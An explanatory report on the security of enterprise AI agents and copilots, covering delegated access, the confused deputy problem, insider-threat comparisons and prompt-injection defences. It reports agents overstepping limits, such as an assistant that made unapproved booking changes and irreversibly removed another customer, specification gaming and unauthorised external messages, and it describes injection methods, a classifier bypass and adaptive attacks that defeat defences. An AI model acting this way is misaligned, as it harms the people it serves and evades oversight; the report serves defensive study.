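# Security boundaries and attack surfaces of AI agents and copilots with delegated access to company systems

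## What are enterprise agents and copilots, and how do they get access to company systems?

An enterprise agent is a language model that chooses steps towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out inside a company's systems. A copilot is an assistant built into workplace software, such as a mail program or a word processor, that answers questions and drafts text using the company data its user can reach. Both depend on someone granting them access to mailboxes, shared files, customer databases and sometimes payment systems. This access is the security problem, because a person who can influence what the model does may be able to use that access.

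Copilots and agents have become harder to tell apart. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft (2026) put Chat, which answers questions, and Cowork, which carries out whole tasks, behind one start page. Microsoft also said that nearly 80% of Fortune 500 companies use Cowork. That is a share of companies, not employees, though one customer, the drugmaker Lilly, has more than 5,000 monthly users. At the same event, Microsoft began releasing Autopilot, an agent that works without waiting for a prompt and has its own identity, memory and tools, and a named manager.

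*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agentic system as one that takes in instructions, retrieves further context based on them, processes the results, may take action, and returns a response. The paper's project excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer from them, so a copilot that answers questions this way would be covered only if it could also take actions such as sending email. This exclusion only sets the project's scope, and a company can still lose data through an assistant that only reads.

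### One request, from question to action

Suppose a purchasing employee asks a copilot to find what a supplier agreed about delivery dates and to set up a call with the supplier this week.

The employee has already signed in. Microsoft 365 Copilot applies the same multifactor authentication and device rules as the rest of Microsoft 365, according to Microsoft. The employee's question then goes to the harness, the software that passes instructions and data to the model and carries out the tool calls it requests. The harness starts to assemble a prompt from the provider's standing instructions, the question, earlier parts of the conversation and descriptions of the available tools.

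Copilot then retrieves data, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It queries Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read an organisation's mail, chats and documents, and adds what it finds to the prompt. The search covers only what this employee has permission to open, so it returns the mail thread with the supplier but not the finance director's private folder, unless someone has shared that folder too widely. Employees can also exclude work data from a question with a switch that Microsoft labels Work IQ.

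The harness sends the enlarged prompt to the model, which returns text. That text may be an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters, here a calendar entry with an attendee and a time. The model has no connection to the calendar, so the harness reads the request, applies any rules it enforces, and runs or refuses the call. In Microsoft's Cowork, the harness asks the employee for approval before it sends an email or schedules a meeting. The employee can approve, reject, or approve and have Cowork remember the answer for the rest of the conversation. Cowork can also run prompts on a schedule, so some requests start when nobody is present.

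Once the call has run, its result (a confirmation, or an error about a clash) goes back to the model as more text, and the model produces another call or a final answer. Booth and colleagues draw this as a loop that may repeat several times. Each pass adds text to the prompt, and after a few passes most of it can easily come from people other than the employee who asked.

Copilot keeps the exchange in the employee's chat history. Many agents also have memory, which is material that the harness saves and loads into later prompts. Text that an agent reads during one task can therefore affect what it does in a later one, even for another user.

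The calendar in this example comes from the same vendor as the copilot. To reach anything else, the agent needs a connector, which lets it read from or act in another service. Many companies now build connectors on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives agents a uniform way to find and call outside tools and data. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but the protocol is clearly common.

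The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides a connection between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that the employee uses. It holds the whole conversation, decides which connections to allow and handles consent. For each outside service, the host starts a client that connects to exactly one server, the program that offers that service's tools and data. Under MCP's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host enforces this. The separation does not extend to the model's prompt, where the host combines text from all the servers, so text from one server can influence the call that the model requests from another.

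The July 2026 version of the protocol made each request self-contained and put the tool's name in the message header. A company's gateway can now allow or block calls to a particular tool without reading the message body.

### Who is asking, and what may they do?

A service that receives a tool call has to handle both authentication and authorisation, which are easily confused. Authentication means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation means granting a principal access to something. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives both definitions and defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". A principal can be a person, an organisation or a program.

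After sign-in, a server issues a token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a service within stated limits for a stated time, so nobody has to type a password for each call. The usual standard for this is OAuth, which MCP adopted as its main method of authorising agents. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, adds a uniform way to establish who signed in. When an employee clicks "allow" to connect an agent to the company's file store, the agent receives a token through OAuth that might permit it to read files for an hour, but it never receives the employee's password. This is delegated access, which is permission to act in a system on behalf of another principal. A thief can often use a stolen token as easily as its owner can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore recommends short-lived tokens, each good for one task and one resource, and keeping longer-lived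 credentials out of the text that the model sees.

Work that runs overnight with no employee signed in usually relies on a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. One product can act both under its own identity and on behalf of an employee. Microsoft's Payables Agent, for example, turns emailed invoices into draft entries in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting system. The agent has its own user identity in Business Central, with permissions that an administrator assigns, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*. For mailbox access, Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent (preview)* describes the agent as running as a background task in the context of the employee who activated it. Processing a single invoice can therefore involve two identities, even before one service passes a request to another.

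An agent with a valid token may still lack the authority to take a particular action. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that discovers a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both pass the payment system's checks, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI proposes tying authority to the task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

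A security boundary is a line that data or commands can cross only if an enforced rule allows it. Microsoft describes two for Copilot. The first is the edge of the Microsoft 365 service, which customer data does not leave. The second is the signed-in user's permissions, which limit what each request can fetch within the service. An instruction to the model to leave salary files alone is not a security boundary, because the harness will still fetch the files if the model requests them and the user's permissions allow it.

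NIST defines an *attack surface* as the points where an attacker can try to enter a system, cause an effect on it or extract data from it. For a conventional payroll program, these include the login page, the network ports and the file formats it accepts. An agent's attack surface also includes all the text it reads. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that every component of an agentic system, including its tools, data sources and memory, widens the attack surface.

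In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The attacker doesn't need an account at the company, only a way to get text to the model, which receives instructions and data in one stream.

Least privilege is the rule that a principal should get only the permissions its task needs. It comes from the same 1975 paper that defined a principal. The rule works well for a backup program, which does the same thing every night, but it is harder to apply to an agent, which chooses its steps as it works. Booth and colleagues put an open question to the industry: how can anyone establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment what actions it will need to take?

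### The confused deputy

One of the central security problems of agents is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. (Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.) Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it a licence to write files in that directory.

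The company's billing records were in a file in the same directory. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler asked to open the file, the operating system checked the compiler's licence, which was valid, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes, and none of them works. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want to send output there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to modify the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The code was correct until the engineers added the licence.

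According to Hardy, the compiler "serves two masters". It got one authority from the user who ran it and another from its licence, and it had no way to specify which to use for a given write. This made it a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than its caller and that the caller can cause to misuse that authority. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to write there.

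The accident was possible because of ambient authority. A program has ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system allows the action based on the program's overall permissions, regardless of who wanted it. A copilot that works with all of its user's permissions has this kind of authority. The harness holds a token that grants access to everything the employee can open, so a tool call only has to name the file.

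Attaching the right authority to each action is harder for an agent than for the compiler. Tymshare's programmers could tell which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the user's output, so they could in principle have given each the right authority. A model receives the employee's request, a supplier's email and a web page as one text, and no line of code marks which of them led to a tool call.

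The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a present-day version, in which a hypothetical procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to alter contracts and approve payments, which the logs record as the trusted agent's actions. The scenario combines a break-in, in which the compromised tool passes on the agent's privileges, with the confused deputy problem Hardy described, in which the requests lead the agent to misuse its own authority.

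### An invoice assistant

In a hypothetical example, a mid-sized manufacturer has an invoice assistant that reads mail sent to the company's invoice address, looks up the matching purchase order and supplier record, and prepares a payment. An accounts payable employee releases the payment. The assistant signs in with its own service account, and accounts staff can type instructions to it.

| System | What the assistant can read | What it can change | Who can put text there |
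|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox | All messages and attachments | Nothing | Anyone who knows the address |
| Purchase orders | Open orders, with prices and quantities | Nothing | Purchasing staff, and suppliers through order comments |
| Supplier records | Names, addresses, bank details, notes | Nothing | Accounts staff, and suppliers through a contact-details form |
| Payment system | Earlier payments and their status | Creates drafts with payee, account number, amount, date and reference | Accounts staff |

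Real products come close to this. Microsoft's Payables Agent reads PDF invoices from a mailbox, identifies the vendor and drafts a purchase invoice. It processes any email with a PDF attachment that reaches the mailbox, within limits on size and number. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* therefore recommends an internal mailbox that vendors do not know about, so that employees see each invoice first and can spot fraud. This keeps strangers from writing to the agent directly, but a forwarded PDF still contains the supplier's text, and a busy employee may not notice everything in it. Any new vendor record the agent creates stays blocked until a person unblocks it. The agent does not match invoices against purchase orders or look for anomalies, and it posts nothing to the accounts without human approval.

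The invented assistant can only fill in a draft, but the draft contains an account number, which the assistant copies from whatever it has read. A false number in an email could end up there even though the supplier's record, which the assistant cannot change, stays correct. If the payment system took the account number from the supplier's record instead, the assistant could still choose the wrong supplier or amount, but an email could no longer supply the destination. The problem with the first design is close to Hardy's point about the compiler, where the trouble began because a caller could name any file and the compiler would write to it using its own authority.

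### Who runs the agent

The manufacturer could run this assistant itself or use one that a provider runs. In what OpenAI calls the enterprise-managed arrangement, the company operates the harness and the machines it runs on, and controls the credentials and access rules. The provider supplies the model, which receives prompts from the harness and returns text. The emails and supplier records in those prompts still leave the company's machines for the provider to process. Running the harness in-house also does not isolate it. A harness on an employee's laptop can reach whatever the laptop can reach, unless other controls on the laptop prevent it.

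The provider of a platform-managed agent also operates the harness, and is responsible for securing the service and keeping each customer's data separate. The company still decides who may use the agent, which data and applications it may access, what authority to delegate, and when a person must approve an action. If the platform stores credentials, the provider must protect them and the company must limit what they allow. Microsoft 365 Copilot and the Payables Agent are both platform-managed. Microsoft keeps the Payables Agent's prompts and outputs for 20 days, and its staff can see them only as part of a customer's support request.

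In a mixed arrangement, a harness on a provider's platform can call a connector inside the company's network. The company is still in charge of that connector, even though the request comes from outside.

OpenAI sells models and hosted agents, so it has an interest in how responsibility for them is divided. Its account makes the person or organisation that deployed an agent responsible for the outcome. OpenAI accepts that the customer may be unable to inspect parts of the infrastructure, and advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply. If the invoice assistant ran on a provider's platform and prepared a wrong payment, the manufacturer could check the log of its own payment system, but to see the prompt that led to the payment, it would depend on whatever records the provider had kept and was willing to share.

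## Is an agent like a privileged employee, and how much access should it have?

Security teams use the term *insider threat* for someone who misuses legitimate access to an organisation. Privileged staff, such as system administrators and finance managers, worry them most because their accounts can change records or move money. Firewalls and passwords do little against people who already have a login and a reason to be there. Many writers on agents now apply this idea to them. The telecoms company Ericsson described agents as "new insiders" in comments to NIST, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup of more than 80 such comments from March 2026.

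An agent resembles a privileged employee because it signs in with valid credentials, often has access to several systems at once, and uses an account that people and other programs trust. If an attacker takes control of it, its actions can look like routine work. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warn in their May 2026 guidance that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat, taking data or disabling defences while the agent seems to function normally.

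Their procurement scenario, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool and ends up approving payments, shows how a company could get into this position. To reduce friction, the company gives its procurement agent broad access and reviews the permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on that agent's output and accept its actions without checking them. The attacker's changes to contracts and payments then set off no alerts. The scenario is hypothetical and doesn't show how common the risk is, but an auditor would recognise the same problem in a manager who has collected permissions for fifteen years and whom nobody checks any more.

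In another of the agencies' scenarios, the insider is a person. A company gives an agent write access to its devices' entire file systems so that it can install security patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and, in the same request, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A human administrator might have refused, or at least asked why someone from another department wanted the logs deleted.

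### One invoice, handled three ways

OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would handle the same invoice. The employee checks it against the purchase order and the vendor's record, notices anything odd, and decides whether to go ahead or ask someone. The program applies fixed rules quickly and consistently, and stops when an invoice doesn't fit them. The agent can interpret the invoice and the emails about it, choose among its tools, and adapt when information is missing.

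The employee, the program and the agent differ most when something unexpected comes up, such as a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. In OpenAI's account, the employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and escalates the decision, while the program stops because renewal is outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal helps with its task and try to pay.

Companies built their approval policies around people, who usually know when a policy applies to them, though plenty of employees have renewed a subscription without asking for approval.

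### Reachable surface, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI proposes three measures of what an agent could do. Its *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. Its *blast radius* is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome it can produce before another independent decision is needed.

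The manufacturer's invoice assistant has a fairly wide reachable surface, which includes a mailbox, open orders with prices, suppliers' bank details and earlier payments. Its maximum completed effect is small because it can only create drafts, and no money moves until an accounts payable employee releases the payment. The blast radius is larger because the employee may miss a wrong account number in a draft, and because it includes any misuse of what the assistant has read.

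Suppose the manufacturer lets the assistant release payments under £1,000 without approval. The assistant can read the same information as before, but it can now send money instead of only drafting payments. Because the £1,000 limit applies to each payment separately, 200 false invoices arriving overnight could lead it to pay out almost £200,000 before anyone gets to work. A daily limit of £5,000, enforced in the payment system, would cap each day's loss at that amount however many invoices arrived.

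A reply tool would increase the blast radius in another way, without giving the assistant any more data. If the assistant could email suppliers to acknowledge their invoices, it could also email one supplier's bank details to a stranger. OpenAI makes a similar point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts answers. A person who approves each outgoing message can limit what the agent sends, but the agent will still have read sensitive records, and the data could still leave by another permitted route.

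### Where the comparison with staff breaks down

An employee who misunderstands a payment rule might make a few wrong payments before a colleague notices, but an agent making payments overnight can repeat the mistake hundreds of times. The six agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

Companies also control privileged staff through the threat of punishment. An administrator who reads the chief executive's mail risks dismissal and perhaps prosecution, and most administrators never try it. Such threats don't work on an agent, and any penalty falls on whoever deployed it, who may not have known about the action. Developers can instead train a model to refuse certain actions, but the company using the agent usually can't inspect that safeguard.

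Strangers can steer an agent by getting it to read their text, much as they trick employees with deceptive messages, known as phishing. Phishing was by far the most common kind of attack in the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), and 38% of businesses had experienced it in the previous year. An employee who gets a strange request from a supplier can at least phone the supplier to check. A model receives everything as one text, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Employees also differ from one another, whereas a message that fools one copy of a model may well fool the others.

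An agent may overstep without any attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a case that Australia's ABC News reported on 10 August. An AI assistant asked to book gym classes made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The Directorate links the case to *specification gaming*, in which an agent technically achieves its goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. The six agencies give the workplace example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots.

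Existing rules for reporting security incidents do not fit such cases well. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the current US definitions don't suit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published a new definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It covers significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they add that the practices may also apply to those that deploy them.

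In some respects, a company can control an agent much more closely than a person. It can issue a token that covers one folder and expires after an hour, run the agent on an isolated machine with no route to the internet, and record every tool call that passes through the harness. It can also restore an earlier version of the agent if a new one behaves badly. A human administrator remembers what they have seen, carries a phone and usually has a standing login. Few companies watch their staff as closely as they could watch an agent. In a survey by DSIT and the Home Office, only 30% of British businesses monitored users at all.

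However, a company has to set these controls up. The six agencies point out that tools may act outside the company's monitoring, and that an agent's logs can be so long and repetitive that people struggle to find useful information in them. Entries from a misused agent can also look legitimate.

### Are these just old permission problems?

In *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) argues, with good reason, that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. If a copilot shows the finance director's folder to the whole company because someone shared it too widely, that mistake was made before the copilot arrived. The six agencies' examples of excessive permissions are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox, and both would be mistakes in any program. The agencies advise companies to manage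 agent security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops sign-in standards, told NIST that the most pressing threat to agent systems today is people sharing their own passwords, keys and tokens with agents, "not a novel technical exploit". It compares this to giving another person your password. Security teams would have recognised the problem decades ago. Many companies also had older permission problems that they hadn't solved before they adopted agents. In the British survey, 73% of businesses restricted administrator rights, and 47% used two-factor authentication.

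FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, argues, however, that current frameworks do not fully cover agents, because the attack surface includes the agent itself as well as the systems around it. NIST made a similar distinction when it asked for comments in January 2026. It acknowledged that agents share some weaknesses with other software, such as faulty authentication, and asked about the risks that arise when a model's output drives other software. Those risks include agents that harm security without any malicious input.

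NIST published a summary of the answers in May 2026 as report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents present novel security threats, that concerns about these threats are a barrier to adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting. This is weaker evidence against Cosgrove than it may seem, because NIST had asked specifically about the risks that set agents apart, and many of the respondents sell agents or security products.

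Respondents mostly chose familiar remedies. In the Technology Policy Institute's roundup, the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. The most frequently recommended controls were least privilege, isolation and oversight of the agent while it runs. Several respondents also wanted human oversight to increase with the stakes. They wanted at least one enforced control outside the model because they did not trust a model to refuse malicious instructions.

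Cosgrove's view explains how much harm an agent can do better than it explains how the harm starts. A booking system that lets one customer's assistant remove another customer from a waiting list presumably already had a weak access check. But few gym members would have looked for that weakness, and this member had only asked for a class. Well-managed permissions would not resolve the subscription case either, because the renewal breaks no payment rule.

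### How much access should a company give?

The six agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They say to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

On a strict reading, the invoice assistant fails this test because it reads suppliers' bank details and prepares payments. The manufacturer could limit it to sorting invoices and matching them to order numbers, and have the payment system take account numbers from the supplier records. That version might pass, although order prices can be sensitive too.

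The agencies advise limiting agents to low-risk work, but the same document recommends temporary credentials for privileged actions and, for high-stakes actions, human approval on top of agreement among several agents. Neither would be necessary if agents only did low-risk work, so the agencies seem to expect some companies to go further than they advise. They also recommend starting with little access, widening it in phases and reducing it again after failures.

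OpenAI also proposes granting access in phases. A company should first give the agent a clearly defined purpose and only the access that purpose requires. As the security team gathers evidence that the limits work, it can consider expanding what the agent may do. Before each expansion, the team should document credible ways the agent could fail or be misused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. Monitoring and recovery also have to keep up with each expansion.

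OpenAI gains when companies widen access, but its argument against being too strict is reasonable. Controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push staff towards less governed tools. An employee who can't use the approved assistant may paste the same invoice into a personal account.

The main disagreement is about who can raise the limit on an agent's access, and when. The agencies want companies to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. Under OpenAI's approach, each company can allow more access based on its own evidence.

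OpenAI doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and reliability takes a long time to demonstrate. A rule of thumb in statistics is that after *n* independent trials with no failures, the true failure rate is below 3/*n*, with about 95% confidence. If the invoice assistant handles 3,000 invoices without a serious error, the manufacturer can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%, according to the Technology Policy Institute. Those 3,000 invoices would be enough to demonstrate 99.9%, but 99.999% would take about 300,000.

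The calculation also assumes that future invoices will resemble past ones. An attacker will look for the invoice most likely to cause a failure, so a clean record on ordinary work is poor evidence of how the agent will handle malicious input. OpenAI tells companies to test agents with malicious instructions hidden in retrieved content, which helps, but testers can only try the attacks they think of. An enforced limit is therefore a better reason to widen access than a good record. If the £5,000 daily cap works, the manufacturer knows the most it can lose in a day through the assistant's payments, without having to estimate how often the assistant goes wrong. The term "low-risk" is also more useful if it refers to the worst thing an agent could complete instead of how routine its task sounds.

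### How much access do companies actually give?

Good figures are scarce because official surveys measure AI use, not the permissions AI systems have. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues based on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Large firms are more likely to use AI, which partly explains why Cowork is so common among the Fortune 500.

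Bonney and colleagues found that most firms that had adopted AI used it narrowly, with 57% using it in one to three business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, and sourcing, where a procurement agent would work, was among the least common. Two thirds used AI only to help with tasks, not to replace them or create new ones. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, but the response rate was only around 10%. The survey also doesn't distinguish between a firm with a chatbot and a firm whose agent can change the accounts.

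There is less research on agents in particular. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on 306 survey responses and 20 in-depth interviews. In that study, 68% of the agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, according to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). The study is a year old, and agents have taken on longer tasks since then. The number of steps is also a poor guide to access, since an agent can send a payment in one step.

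Software developers have probably given agents the most access. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of one software organisation, 32 of 33 respondents to one questionnaire said that their agent could edit files, run commands or open changes for review. The question did not distinguish between what the tool could do and what the respondent let it do.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied that choice more directly in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewing 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveying 115. Participants were generally comfortable with bounded, low-risk access, but more reluctant about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the intended task. Those preferences are close to the six agencies' position. But the participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and Salerno and colleagues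 also found that time pressure affected how closely people checked what an agent did.

Trade-press figures suggest much looser practice. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and that 49% can audit every action an agent takes. The 70% is very unlikely to be a share of all organisations, because so few US firms use AI at all. It also doesn't separate trivial actions, such as filing a meeting note, from serious ones, such as paying a supplier.

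The British survey is a firmer but indirect measure of how prepared companies are. Between August and December 2025, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of that group, 24% had security practices for managing its risks, or about 7% of all British businesses. The question covered all kinds of AI, and some of the businesses without such practices had not yet started using it. Still, a company needs controls before it can follow OpenAI's approach of widening access as controls are shown to work, and most of these businesses had none specific to AI.

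## Why can the model not be trusted to separate instructions from data?

When the invoice assistant reads a supplier's email, the model has to work out which parts of its prompt to follow and which only to read. It usually gets this right, but no rule forces it to, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks there may never be one.

In December 2025, David C set out the NCSC's argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing models with databases. Many websites build database commands partly from what visitors type. Careless programmers used to paste the visitor's text straight into a command written in SQL, the usual database language. If that text was valid SQL, the database could run it, letting a stranger read or change the records. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, with a parameterised query. The program gives the database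 a fixed command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. Because the command is already set, the database treats anything in the gap as a value to store or look up.

A model does not process instructions and data separately. It splits the whole prompt into tokens (here short pieces of text, not credentials) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Harnesses put markers around the operator's instructions, the user's question and the results of tool calls, and developers train models to take account of them. But the markers are also tokens and, like the rest of the prompt, they influence the prediction by making some continuations more likely than others.

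This is why the NCSC calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could in principle have repaired Hardy's compiler, but David C argues that nobody can do the same for a model, so companies have to make attacks less likely and limit what a successful one can do. Designers should assume that an attacker could get direct access to any tool the model can call. For the invoice assistant, this means asking what would happen if anyone who knew the invoice address could create payment drafts. If a company can't accept the consequences, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

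### Is the problem permanent?

David C is not entirely consistent about whether prompt injection can be fixed. David C writes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully solve it as programmers solved SQL injection, but elsewhere says flatly that the risk can't be mitigated. The argument supports only the weaker wording. Next-token prediction explains why there is no guarantee that a model will separate instructions from data, but it doesn't determine how often the model will fail. Training might make failures extremely rare without making them impossible. The argument is also about current models and doesn't rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data separate throughout.

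*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have to decide which factual claims to believe. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and mention that the department head has approved it. The mention of approval is a factual claim, and it could be false. An agent that ignored all such claims would be safe from false ones, but it would also ignore genuine approvals.

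They turn this into a short proof. An agent faces two situations with exactly the same information, including the results of any checks it has made. In one, the approval is real and the agent should pay. In the other, an attacker invented the approval. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it pays with the same probability, *p*, in both. Its chance of wrongly refusing the genuine request is 1 − *p*, and its chance of wrongly paying the attacker is *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A better model with the same information can't change that.

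The proof doesn't establish that such pairs of situations exist in every company. If the agent can look up the approval in the expenses system, it has different information in the two cases and the proof no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue less formally that attackers can always invent new claims, while each method of checking covers only some of them. That seems right, but the problem isn't unique to language models. A clerk who had only the email would face the same choice, and would normally phone the department head to check.

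No current method guarantees that a model will ignore malicious text, but nobody has shown that the problem is permanent. Some errors also occur because users don't say what an agent may not do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this in 100 scenarios without an attacker. A colleague's email asked the agent to do an internal task, which the user had authorised, and to send a message to an outsider, which the user had not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

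### What the model-level defences do

Developers have three main ways to make a model less likely to follow injected instructions: trying to detect attacks, training the model to give some sources priority over others, and marking untrusted text. David C describes all three as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one.

A detector is usually a second, smaller model that scores incoming text before the main model acts on it. The harness blocks or flags text that scores above a threshold. In 2025, researchers got past a classifier of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Lists of forbidden phrases are even weaker, because an attacker can reword the text to avoid them.

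Detectors also struggle when the text looks ordinary. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which claimed an authority the user had not given in one version and was neutral in the other. They ran two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on the emails and measured how often each rated an email with a false claim as more suspicious than a neutral one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test was hard because Meta trained the detectors to spot text that tries to override a model's instructions, and these emails contained none. A false claim of authority is also hard to recognise without knowing what the user authorised, information the detectors did not have.

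Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. Suppose the invoice mailbox receives 10,000 emails a month, of which ten are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails would flag nine of the malicious emails and about 100 harmless ones. Someone in accounts would have to check them all, and might soon start approving them without reading them.

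Developers can train the main model to rank instructions by their source. They show it many prompts in which, for example, a web page contradicts the user, and reward it for following the user. The ranking, often called an instruction hierarchy, places the developer's instructions above the user's and both above text that a tool returns. The harness cannot enforce this ranking because it is a learned tendency of the model.

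Training a model to resist injection can also have odd side effects. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked both versions to summarise emails from their paired set, without authorising any replies. On the emails that claimed false authority, ordinary Llama sent an unauthorised reply 54% of the time and SecAlign 88%. On a separate set of 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign reported only 55% of them to the user, compared with 90% for ordinary Llama. A model that has learned to disregard suspicious text may therefore also fail to mention it. This was one training method on one fairly old model, which is too little evidence to conclude that such training generally backfires.

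Marking alters the prompt without changing the model. In spotlighting, the harness adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model how to treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the request comes last in the prompt. Both take little effort, and David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made injection harder.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

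Developers often test a defence by replaying a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can see that an attempt failed and change it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes for 12 defences, most of them originally published with attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an automated method for each defence that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

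Ten of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the table gives their results. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. Automated attacks beat RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100% of the time.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking text or repeating the request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
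| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Detection | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Detection | PIGuard | 71% |
| Detection with a hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Detection with a hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

Some defenses rely on hidden checks. MELON runs a task twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the retrieved text. Data Sentinel gives a second model a trivial task alongside the incoming text and treats the text as suspect if the model fails to complete the task. Both defenses are harder to defeat if the attacker doesn't know what the check is, but MELON failed most of the time even then.

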